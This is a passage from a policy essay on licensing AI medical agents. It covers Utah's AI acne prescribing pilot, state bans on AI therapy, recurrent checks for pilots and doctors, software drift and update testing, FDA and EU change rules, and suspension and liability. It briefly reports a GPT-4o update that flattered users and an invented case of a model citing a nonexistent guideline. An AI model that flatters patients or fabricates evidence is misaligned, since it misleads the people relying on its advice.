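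Withholding tools also does not prevent bad advice. An agent with no access to the pharmacy can still tell a patient to double his dose with the pills he has at home. A license should therefore record which limits the software enforces and which are only instructions, and examiners should test compliance with the instructions much more thoroughly.

### Utah's acne program

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. This goes further than renewing a drug a doctor has already chosen, but the limits are tight. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the program lasts one year, covers only mild-to-moderate acne, and lets the AI choose from eight approved topical treatments.

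ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how patients get prescriptions through the company's app. An adult living in Utah proves her identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. The app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 more patients, a physician reviews each case afterward. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every escalation or side effect. Before each step, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

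If 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (by the rule of three). That would be weak evidence of safety for blood thinners, but Nolla's chief executive says that the side effects of the eight treatments are limited to irritation or dryness where the patient applies them. The short list of drugs thus limits the harm from treatment even when the diagnosis is wrong. The larger risk is a missed diagnosis, since some skin cancers look like a pimple that won't heal.

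The legal limits are just as narrow. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from licensing rules only for services described in the company's proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. The department's earlier *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes each such agreement as a test of "one particular mode of delivery". Nolla drafted its proposal, much as a company would draft its specifications under Cicero's bill. But Utah has to agree to each addition, whereas the bill presumes that AI services are authorized.

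### States that bar AI therapy

Other states bar agents from a whole field, however well the agents perform. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

State laws differ in how strictly they limit AI therapy. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, an app maker's comparison of statutes, finds that in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont, a company may offer AI therapy only if a licensed professional delivers it. Illinois also forbids therapists to let AI make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Tennessee's law only stops companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional, so a chatbot there could hold the same conversations if it isn't presented as one.

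California's legislature also passed a bill on AI therapy, but Moen reports that it was vetoed. The bill's sponsor, quoted by Ibarra (2026) in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some Limits*, wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. Utah permits mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars companies from selling what users type.

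A ban on AI agents is easier to defend for therapy than for acne treatment. Therapy is conversation, so withholding tools from the agent can't make it safe, whereas an agent treating acne can be restricted to a list of mild creams to limit the harm it does. A ban also doesn't rely on the agent to notice that a client has become suicidal.

However, people can have much the same conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. Nevada's law covers systems "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care, which seems to leave out general chatbots unless their makers present them as therapists. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that therapy and companionship had become the most frequently mentioned uses of generative AI. A ban might therefore move some people from a product designed for therapy to one that isn't. Laws on companion chatbots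 fill part of the gap. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that these laws commonly require crisis protocols and ban misrepresenting licensed professional services, though nine of the twelve take effect only in 2027.

Few legislators have tried letting the professions' own regulators decide. Shumate and colleagues found 143 state bills relevant to AI in mental health between January 2022 and May 2025, and only 17 gave professional licensing boards any oversight. A board could, for example, let an agent guide adults through exercises for insomnia and send everyone else to a therapist. Illinois's law would probably forbid this even if excellent evidence supported it. Cicero's bill is much more permissive. It would create a class of license for therapy and coaching that can start from an existing diagnosis, a referral or a "patient-identified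 condition". Under the last option, a man who thinks he is merely stressed could begin treatment without any clinician checking whether he is right.

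## Recurrent checks and software updates

An agent's examination scores and supervised cases show how it performed when it was tested, but it can change afterward. Pilots and doctors also change after their tests, mostly by forgetting, and recurrent checks are meant to measure how much they have lost.

### What an airline captain has to keep passing

Under the federal rules in the eCFR, an American airline captain must have passed a proficiency check in her aircraft type within the past 12 months, and either another check or an approved simulator course within the past six months. In a proficiency check, an FAA inspector or a check pilot (a pilot qualified to test others) tests her on a set list of procedures and maneuvers. Once a year she must also pass a line check, in which a check pilot watches her fly a typical route. Co-pilots can go twice as long between proficiency checks.

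If the captain fails a maneuver, the check pilot may retrain her on the spot and let her repeat it. If she still can't do it, the airline cannot use her until she passes a check. A pilot who hasn't made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days must also make three under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

Airlines can instead propose their own program under the rules in the eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program*. Its cycle initially lasts up to 24 months, and the FAA can extend it to 36 if the airline justifies the extension. Each training session includes a "First Look", in which pilots perform certain tasks before any briefing or practice. This shows how much skill they have lost since the last session, which rehearsing first would hide. The airline may also replace scheduled line checks with unannounced ones.

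### Whether the checks make flying safer

Every airline has to check its pilots, so researchers have no airline without checks to use for comparison. The closest thing to an experiment involves the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small twin-engine turboprop with a bad safety record. The FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 108* (2008) required special training for MU-2 pilots, including recurrent training for those already flying it. According to FLYING, the plane's accident rate then fell 80%, from 3.78 to 0.75 per 100,000 flight hours.

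Recurrent training probably caused some of the drop, but nobody can say how much. The same regulation also changed the experience and operating requirements. AIN (2010) credits the rule with an enormous benefit, but also reports that accidents had become rare well before it took effect. The FAA also acted after a run of accidents, when the rate was likely to fall somewhat anyway.

The evidence about what pilots forget is better. A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found their handling of the controls mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the airplane's position without a map display. The study, which the Flight Safety Foundation summarized, cited a 1971 research report that found that well-learned hand-eye flying skills survived even four months without practice.

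Fixed checks can also lead pilots to train for the check itself. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as stalls, first in the familiar form and then as a surprise. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions but much less consistently to the surprises. European regulators have since moved away from fixed checks. EASA (2019) proposed letting airlines replace their usual proficiency checks with evidence-based training, which is designed to "maximise learning and minimise checking".

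### Whether recertification improves care

Doctors face much lighter checks. They renew their state licenses every one to three years, and most states require continuing education but no further examination. Specialty boards require more. The American Board of Surgery replaced its ten-year examination in 2018 with a short open-book assessment every two years. Internists can choose between a long examination every ten years and a few questions each quarter. A doctor who fails a board's assessment can lose her certification and perhaps some hospital privileges, but she keeps her license.

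Internal medicine's board created a natural experiment when it replaced lifelong certificates with ten-year ones in 1990. Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared 105 internists at four veterans' hospitals, some with each kind of certificate, and found no significant difference on any of ten measures of primary care, such as blood-pressure control. In a larger study the same year, Gray and colleagues compared internists who had certified just before and just after the change. The requirement to recertify made no detectable difference to how often patients needed hospital stays that good primary care can prevent. The cost of care grew slightly less for patients of internists who had to recertify, a difference of about 2.5% of the average cost. Several of Gray's team worked for the board, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits.

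These results are compatible with the finding that hospitalists' examination scores predicted their patients' deaths. A test can identify weaker doctors even if requiring everyone to retake it improves no one. A licensing authority could therefore use recurrent checks to find bad agents without expecting the checks to improve them.

Doctors' skills fade at very different speeds. The systematic review *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill at managing a patient's airway in an emergency declines four to six months after training, skill at keyhole surgery after six to eight months, and skill at inserting dialysis catheters only after a year. The reviewed studies found different amounts of skill loss, and many of them tested novices.

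Regular practice seems to help doctors keep their skills. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* found that emergency doctors risked falling below standard if they put in fewer than three breathing tubes a year or supervised fewer than five. Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) found that 12.1% of older patients died within 30 days under hospitalists aged 60 or over, compared with 10.8% under hospitalists younger than 40, but age made no difference among doctors who saw many patients. On this evidence, the 90-day rule for pilots makes sense, and an examination every ten years looks too infrequent and too theoretical to detect a surgeon's loss of manual skill.

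### Software doesn't get rusty

An AI model with fixed weights does not lose skill through disuse. If a clinic switched off its prescription agent for a year and then restarted it in the same configuration, the agent would handle last year's cases as well as before. But this year's cases may be different. For example, a new blood thinner may have come onto the market, or a drug safety warning may have changed which answers are right.

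The mix of patients can also change. Suppose the agent handles 96% of younger patients' requests correctly but only 86% of older patients' requests. If one patient in ten is older, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95%. If the clinic then starts serving a retirement community and the older share rises to 30%, accuracy falls to 93%, even though the software hasn't changed.

This kind of drift can happen too quickly for a yearly check to catch it in time. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis warning tool because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the tool was raising false alarms (Finlayson et al., 2021).

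An agent also changes when someone updates it. The assumption that competence changes slowly is safer for frozen software than for a person, at least while the software's cases stay the same, but it does not hold when the software is updated.

### Updates that made some things worse

An update that improves an AI model overall can still make it worse at particular tasks. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, beat its predecessor o1 on many reasoning tests. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI reported that o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also made things up about twice as often (33% against 16%). AbstentionBench found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

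Later that month, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard test results had looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. An agent that agrees too readily is dangerous in a clinic, where a patient may want to hear that his swollen lip is nothing serious.

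An agent can get worse even if its weights stay the same, and a hash of the weights would not detect the decline. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults in the systems that run Claude models. These faults intermittently degraded answers in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one of them misrouted 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic said its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting.

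These are a few incidents at two companies, so we can't use them to estimate how often updates do harm. They do show that an agent may no longer be safe at a particular job even if its average score has risen or its model hasn't changed.

### Three reasons to test again

A regulator could require a new check after a set time, after a change to the configuration, or after a warning sign from monitoring.

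| Trigger | Example for the prescription agent | What it can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | A test every January | Slow drift in patients, drugs and guidelines | A bad update in February |
| Change to the configuration | A new model or a rewritten referral rule | A bad update, before it reaches patients | Drift, and changes that nobody reports |
| Signal from monitoring | Doctors start rejecting more renewals | Trouble from any cause, if it affects what the clinic measures | Rare or delayed harm |

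The journal proposals schedule checks mainly by elapsed time and add monitoring. Bressman's group sensibly wants to update the benchmarks each year to cover new drugs and guidelines, according to Penn LDI. But if a fault can appear at any time of year, an annual check will find it six months later on average. If the agent handles 2,000 renewals a day and the fault causes mistakes in an extra 2% of them, it will make about 7,300 extra mistakes in those six months.

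Testing after every change closes most of this gap, but it delays the many harmless changes that developers and clinics make, such as new opening hours, as well as some urgent ones. If a developer discovers that its agent misses a dangerous drug interaction, patients shouldn't have to wait weeks for the repair. A regulator could decide in advance how much testing each kind of change needs. New opening hours would need only a note in the log, a new referral rule would need tests of the cases it affects, and a new model would need the full check. For urgent repairs, the regulator could copy the pilots' 90-day rule and let the agent return to work under supervision, with a doctor approving every affected renewal until the new version had passed.

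Monitoring is the only trigger that works when nobody knows that anything has changed, but it needs many cases. If doctors review 5% of an agent's renewals, an agent that handles 2,000 a day produces 100 reviewed cases daily, while one at a small clinic that handles 20 a day produces one. The small clinic could take years to detect a modest decline, so clinics that use the same configuration should pool their results.

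A good regime would use all three triggers. Configuration changes should prompt most of the testing because they cause the sudden shifts. The yearly check can then concentrate on changes in medicine and in the patient population. Some checks should be unannounced, like the no-notice line checks at some airlines, so that the developer can't tune the agent for them.

### Seventeen versions in two years

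Suppose a developer updates the prescription agent every six weeks, producing about 17 versions over a two-year license. A regulator that tests the agent only at renewal tests only one of them, but testing every version takes a lot of test cases.

Now suppose the agent handles 95% of cases correctly, and the regulator wants to know if an update has cut this to 93%. Chance alone will make two samples differ a little. The standard formula for the number of cases needed from each version is

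*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, counting apparent improvements as well as declines (a two-sided test). Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the test's power). So *n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200 cases per version.

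| Fall in accuracy | Cases per version | Cases for 17 versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% to 90% | 430 | 7,300 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 | 37,500 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,100 | 138,000 |
| 95% to 94.5% | 31,000 | 530,000 |

At three minutes per case, a physician would need about 1,900 hours to mark 37,500 cases, or roughly a year of full-time work. A developer whose agent serves hundreds of clinics can easily afford that. But if 500 clinics each ran a different configuration and had to test it themselves, they would have to mark nearly 19 million cases in total. This is another reason to license a type of agent with its main rules fixed. The developer could then test each version of the type once, and each clinic would only need a smaller check on its own patients.

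Software also allows a test with fewer cases. The regulator can give the old and new versions the same cases and count only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the update breaks 3% of cases and repairs 1%, again a net loss of two points, about 780 shared cases would be enough to detect the loss with the same power. This requires a copy of the old version that still runs.

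Even a well-designed series of tests will produce some wrong results. If each test has 80% power, the regulator will miss one in five real declines in performance. Across 16 comparisons between successive versions that are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than half, so an agent that fails a test should get a second test before anyone withdraws it.

Small losses are harder to detect. If each update lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the new version will usually pass a 2,200-case test of whether it is no worse than the previous one. After 16 such updates, the agent's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 87%. The regulator should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally licensed, as well as with the previous one.

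An overall figure can also hide worse performance on the most dangerous cases. If only 4% of patients take a blood thinner, a sample of 2,200 includes 88 of them. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% on these patients takes about 430 blood-thinner cases, so the examiner would have to add more of them to the sample.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the United States, a significant change to an approved medical device generally needs a new submission to the FDA. Filing one every six weeks would be unworkable, so a device's maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application to cover planned updates. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI.

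The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an online briefing by agency staff, explains what goes into a plan. The maker describes each change it intends to make. It sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. If the FDA approves the plan and a later change follows it, the maker can release the change without asking again. If the change isn't in the plan, or fails the plan's tests, the maker will probably need a new submission.

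One of the FDA's examples is a system that uses a drug to help highlight possible cancers during imaging. The plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The maker can release a retrained version that processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, but has to go back to the FDA to use a different dose of the drug.

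The plan also guards against small losses adding up, because the maker must compare each modified version with the device before any changes. A licensing authority could adopt this rule unchanged. For the prescription agent, a plan might let the developer retrain the model to recognize more descriptions of side effects, provided the new version still refers at least 99% of a secret set of dangerous cases. Letting the agent start patients on new drugs would require a new application.

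The plans suit narrow software better than general agents. FDA staff recommend a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify, and the device must keep its intended use. A company that builds an agent on someone else's language model can't describe next year's model. It can commit to tests that any new model would have to pass, though the FDA might not accept such an open-ended plan. The agency allows for automatic updates but says they add complexity and suggests clear limits on their extent.

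The plans are optional. Khan and Saeed cite a study that found limited uptake among the machine-learning devices the FDA authorized in 2024.

### "Substantial modification" in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in its technical file are exempt, much like changes covered by an American plan.

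The Act doesn't say how detailed the advance description has to be. Khan and Saeed also point out that European medical device law has no directly equivalent concept, so a maker may have to judge the same update by two different tests. They would count retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical file. That is sensible because the test depends on the effect on patients rather than on how much code has changed. But the maker would have to measure performance after every retraining to find out whether the new version needs a new assessment.

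Khan and Saeed work through the hardest case, in which a developer retrains the language model inside a system that sorts patients by urgency, and the system's rankings shift. They recommend that the organization responsible for the system retest it on dangerous presentations and on subgroups of patients, inform the notified body, and return to the last validated version in the meantime. This is good advice as long as the developer still offers that version.

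### Yearly reports and missing snapshots

The August version of the Cicero Institute's bill requires each licensed company to submit an annual performance report showing that its model still meets the safety benchmarks set at licensure. The state may suspend a license for "model drift". The benchmarks can cover subgroups of patients and rates of false alarms and missed cases, which is better than a single average. Companies must also report serious harm, material near misses and malfunctions that affect clinical output.

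The bill doesn't require a new test when the company changes its software. With an update every six weeks, one yearly report covers eight or nine versions, and the average could be good even if one month was bad. The state could argue that a heavily altered agent is working outside its scope because it no longer matches the specifications the company submitted, but the bill doesn't define how large a change must be for this to apply. A short amendment could require the company to report results for each version and notify the state before any new model goes live.

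The version snapshots are the bill's best provision for handling software changes. An investigator who wants to know why the agent renewed a patient's prescription in March needs the weights and instructions it used then. Storing them is cheap, because a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 17 versions would fit on a single large hard disk.

Snapshots alone won't reproduce a decision, though. The investigator also needs the patient's messages, the records the agent saw, the answers its tools returned and any random choices the software made. The bill doesn't require snapshots to include these. Two years may also be too short a time to keep snapshots. The bill makes companies carry malpractice cover for as long as patients can sue, plus one year, and in many states patients can sue for two years or longer. A company could therefore face a lawsuit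 after lawfully deleting the software that treated the patient.

The exemption for third-party models that a company can't access is a bigger gap, because in many agents such a model does most of the reasoning, and its developer can change it without asking the company. The exemption is understandable, since no company can store weights it has never held.

The state could instead ask the company to record the exact model version behind each decision, as the developer reports it, and to send the model the same few hundred invented cases every day and keep the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would show that something had changed, even if the developer had announced nothing. The saved answers would also give an investigator a rough picture of how the model behaved in March.

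### When the developer retires the model

A clinic that rents access to a model usually can't run it unchanged for as long as it likes, as it could if it held the model's weights. Developers often let customers choose a dated version, which protects them from unannounced retraining. But developers also retire old versions to free up computers for new ones. Anthropic, for example, has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model.

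Sixty days isn't long for a small deployer. A clinic with 30 renewals a day would need about 73 days to collect 2,200 new cases, and by then the old model would be gone. If the clinic instead ran the replacement silently beside the old model on the same patients, it would need only the 780 shared cases from the earlier example, which would take 26 days. It would then have about a month to adjust its instructions, or to go back to human review if the new model did worse.

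Retiring a model also makes its old decisions harder to investigate. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Investigators could therefore replay a disputed case, but only if the company agreed to run the model again. A regulator could allow rented models in licensed agents only if the developer guarantees this access, gives a minimum period of notice before retiring a model, and keeps the old and new versions running side by side for a time. A single clinic has little power to negotiate these terms with a large developer, but a state would have more if it refused to license agents without them.

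Some clinics may prefer to hold the model's weights themselves and freeze everything. This prevents surprise updates, but the agent becomes outdated. It won't learn about new drugs unless someone adds them to its instructions or records, and security faults may go unrepaired if the developer has abandoned the model. A yearly check makes the most sense for a frozen agent, and the examiner should choose most of the cases from the past year.

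## Suspension, revocation and liability for harm

Checks on an AI agent protect patients only if somebody acts on bad results. For a surgeon, the state medical board can suspend or revoke her license, and a court can order her to pay the patients she injured.

Suppose a surgeon has been operating drunk. The medical board suspends her, which removes the danger, and publishes its decision, which deters other surgeons who drink. It may let her return after treatment, with regular alcohol tests, which corrects her behavior. She also has to explain herself at a hearing, and an injured patient can sue her, so the victim gets some kind of answer. One case can serve all four purposes because the same person caused the danger, can learn from it, has a career to lose and can explain what happened. With an AI agent, the software causes the danger, engineers correct it, a company has the money to lose,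 and it may be unclear who can explain what happened.

### Removing a danger and correcting it

When a state revokes an AI agent's license, every copy has to stop, whereas revoking one surgeon's license leaves the hospital's other surgeons free to operate. If pharmacies accept orders only from copies with a fresh certificate, the state can stop the orders within hours by blocking new certificates. A copy on a clinic's own computer could still give advice, but it couldn't get a drug dispensed.

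A correction can also reach every copy of an agent. Retraining a surgeon may take months and helps only her own patients, while a developer can send a repair to a thousand clinics overnight. However, the repair may be much narrower than what a doctor learns from a mistake. A doctor who nearly kills a patient by missing a drug interaction will probably check more carefully for other interactions too, whereas a developer who adds that interaction to a list has fixed only that one.

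### Deterring the company

The threat of punishment has to fall on the developer, the deployer and the people who run them, because an agent has no career or income to lose. A developer could perhaps train a model to avoid whatever regulators punish, but that is another way of correcting the software, and the regulator would still have to test whether it had worked.

A penalty deters a company only if it costs more, on average, than breaking the rule would save. If skipping a safety test saves $5 million and the regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the penalty has to exceed $5 million / 0.2 = $25 million. A start-up with $1 million in the bank can't pay that, so a larger fine wouldn't deter it any further. Losing its license would end its business, but that threat is weak if the business is about to fail anyway.

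Heavy penalties also give a company a reason to hide its mistakes. A regulator that depends on companies to report faults should therefore punish concealment much more severely than an honest error reported promptly.

### An answer for the patient

Xu (2026) points out in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* that a model's explanation after the fact is another output of the model and not its actual reasoning. However fluently a language model explains why it renewed a prescription, a useful answer needs the agent's logs and a person who has read them and has the power to change something. Bihorac, in the Nonalgorithmic commentary on the Cicero Institute's bill, suggests legislators ask whom the patient can name. For the prescription agent, "the company" is a poor answer if the patient cannot reach anyone there.

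### California's suspension of Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for public service and for driverless testing. The suspension took effect immediately and had no fixed length, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The Times of San Diego reported that the company had five days to challenge it. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver aboard.

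Besides the danger, the order cited the California DMV's finding that Cruise, in a meeting the day after the crash, had failed to disclose the car's attempt to pull over. Cruise disputed this and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging. Driverless Cruise taxis with the same fault could carry passengers for 22 days after the crash, and the DMV could have stopped them three weeks earlier if it had understood on October 3 what the car had done.

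In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars to change how they behave after a crash. This fix took about five weeks. Regaining trust took much longer, and Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise's fines over the crash and its reporting came to about $2.1 million. General Motors also blamed the cost of competing in a crowded market, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. Still, a rival studying the case would have had far more reason to fear a suspension than a fine.

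### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes a June executive order as having set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to advanced models. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

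California had suspended one service, whereas the federal government removed two models that other companies could build on. Withdrawing a model stops every agent that depends on it, even licensed agents with excellent records.

A clinic network whose agent handled 2,000 renewals a day would have had 38,000 requests in those 19 days. It could have sent them to doctors, or switched the agent to an older model or a competitor's. But if the license covered only the configuration the regulator had tested, switching models would have made the agent unlicensed. The simplest remedy is for the developer to have a backup configuration tested and licensed in advance. The backup should use another company's model, since an order against one company may cover several of its models at once.

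### A service too widely used to suspend

Suspending Cruise was easy because its passengers could take a taxi, a bus or a rival's driverless car. Suspending Utah's prescription pilot, as the state's medical board wanted, would also have been easy, because doctors were still approving its renewals. It would be much harder to suspend an agent that had been renewing prescriptions for half a state for five years.

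We can work out when a suspension does more good than harm. Suppose a fault in the agent seriously harms a fraction *e* of patients who would have been fine with a doctor. If the state suspends the agent, doctors can take over a fraction *f* of the requests. The other patients run out of their drugs, and a fraction *h* of them come to serious harm. Suspension is safer if

(1 − *f*) × *h* < *e*

Suppose the fault harms one patient in 5,000 and a missed renewal harms one in 1,000. If doctors can take over 90% of the requests, suspension harms 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one patient in 10,000, and the state should suspend the agent. If they can take over only half, suspension harms one in 2,000, and keeping the faulty agent is safer. The two options are equally harmful when doctors can take over 80%.

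A successful agent lowers *f* over time, because clinics stop hiring people to handle renewals and the doctors who used to handle them take on other work. A fault that would have justified suspending the agent in its first year may therefore not justify suspending it in its fifth.

Aviation has had a similar problem with aircraft. In October 2018, faulty software helped cause the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months. Airlines canceled flights and used other aircraft, and most passengers still got where they were going. Regulators had overestimated how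 much the plane was needed, underestimated the danger, or both.

A regulator can protect its power to suspend an agent by preparing for the suspension in advance. It could require each clinic to show that it can handle urgent renewals without the agent, and test this by shutting the agent down unannounced for one afternoon a year. It could also write an emergency rule that lets pharmacists extend existing prescriptions for 30 days if the agent goes down. That rule would lower *h* sharply, because most patients would still have their pills.

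### Penalties short of suspension

A regulator whose only sanction is suspension will often do nothing. Even before the October 2023 crash, the California DMV had used a milder measure. After a collision with a fire truck, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet on the road, InsideEVs reported.

California has since written such measures into its rules. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the new rules the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

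Since July 1, 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, Inside Global Tech reports. The car news site WheelFront says the notices carry no fine and treats this as a weakness, but a fine of a few hundred dollars wouldn't deter a large company much. The notice is more useful because one car's illegal turn is evidence about every car with the same software. The DMV could respond to a run of notices by banning the fleet from a particular junction until the company fixed the problem.

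Most of these restrictions have equivalents for a prescription agent. Limiting the drugs it may renew, for example, is much like limiting a car's speed. Fleet size is an exception, because halving the number of cars roughly halves the miles they drive, but halving the number of copies of an agent may not reduce the number of cases handled if the remaining copies can take on the extra ones. The regulator would have to cap the number of cases instead.

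A state could set out its responses in advance, for example like this:

| What the state finds | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| One wrong quantity, with no harm | Requires a report and the logs within 72 hours |
| Several missed questions about side effects | Has a doctor approve every renewal until a new version passes its tests |
| A dangerous interaction with one drug | Bans renewals of that drug |
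| Serious harm with an unknown cause | Suspends the current version and sends cases to the licensed backup or to doctors |
| A false safety report | Revokes the company's license and bars the managers responsible |

The August version of the Cicero Institute's bill would allow most of this. The director of the state's licensing division could reprimand or fine a company, put it on probation, or restrict, suspend or revoke its license. The director would have to support each adverse decision with written findings and substantial evidence, and the company could appeal to a court. This process is reasonable for a revocation but slow for an emergency. The bill has no emergency suspension, so a state would have to rely on its general administrative law, which usually lets an agency suspend a license before holding a hearing. Putting this power in the bill would be safer.

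The bill would also stop other licensing boards from disciplining people in ways that restrict reliance on a licensed agent, though the boards would keep their authority over a doctor's independent conduct. It's unclear which rule would apply to a doctor who approved 200 of the agent's orders an hour without reading them. A medical board should be able to discipline her, and legislators could easily make that explicit in the bill.

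### Closing down an agent

A doctor who closes her practice normally has to give patients reasonable notice, often about 30 days, so that they can find someone else. An agent can become unavailable the same day if its company goes bankrupt or loses its license.

The Cicero bill requires every licensed company to have an approved wind-down plan for such cases. The plan must name a "successor data custodian", such as a state repository, which would receive all patient data within 72 hours in a format that other systems can read. The company must set aside enough money for the transfer and post a bond of at least $50,000 for claims and failures that its insurance doesn't cover. If the company won't carry out the plan, the state can seize the bond to do so.

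This is a good way to prevent lost records, and patients of ordinary clinics would benefit from something similar. But the bill doesn't require the company to arrange for anyone to take over patients' care. A woman with five blood-pressure pills left needs a prescription more urgently than she needs her file in a repository. The minimum bond is also small. If the agent had 100,000 patients, it would provide 50 cents for each. A stronger plan would name clinicians who had agreed in advance to take urgent cases, and would require a larger bond for agents with more patients.

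### One wrong dose under two kinds of law

License penalties don't pay for a patient's hospital stay, so she has to make a claim to recover that money. In American law, her main choices are malpractice, which depends on whether someone's conduct was reasonable, and product liability, which depends on whether a product was defective.

Xu illustrates the difference with an invented case. An 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat weighs 58 kilograms and has a blood creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.7 milligrams per deciliter. A hospital's language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day. The prescribing information halves that dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, and having a creatinine level of 1.5 or more. This patient meets all three. The model cites a guideline that doesn't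 exist, a busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

In a malpractice suit, the patient would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the bleed. The first looks easy to show, because a careful doctor would have checked three numbers against the label. Xu writes that the doctor would bear the main liability under current law, but finds this incomplete because the invented evidence made the error look well supported. Xu would move part of the liability to the developer if three conditions hold: the output was wrong in a way that could do real harm, it came with fabricated evidence, and checking it was infeasible under real working conditions. The third condition is doubtful here, since looking up the label takes about a minute. It would be much easier to meet if the model had misreported a laboratory result from a long record.

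In a product liability suit, the patient would argue that the software was defective. In many states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. She has a good alternative to propose, since a few lines of ordinary code could compare the three numbers with the label and block the order. Her case would be much harder if the agent had missed a rare side effect that no known design could reliably catch.

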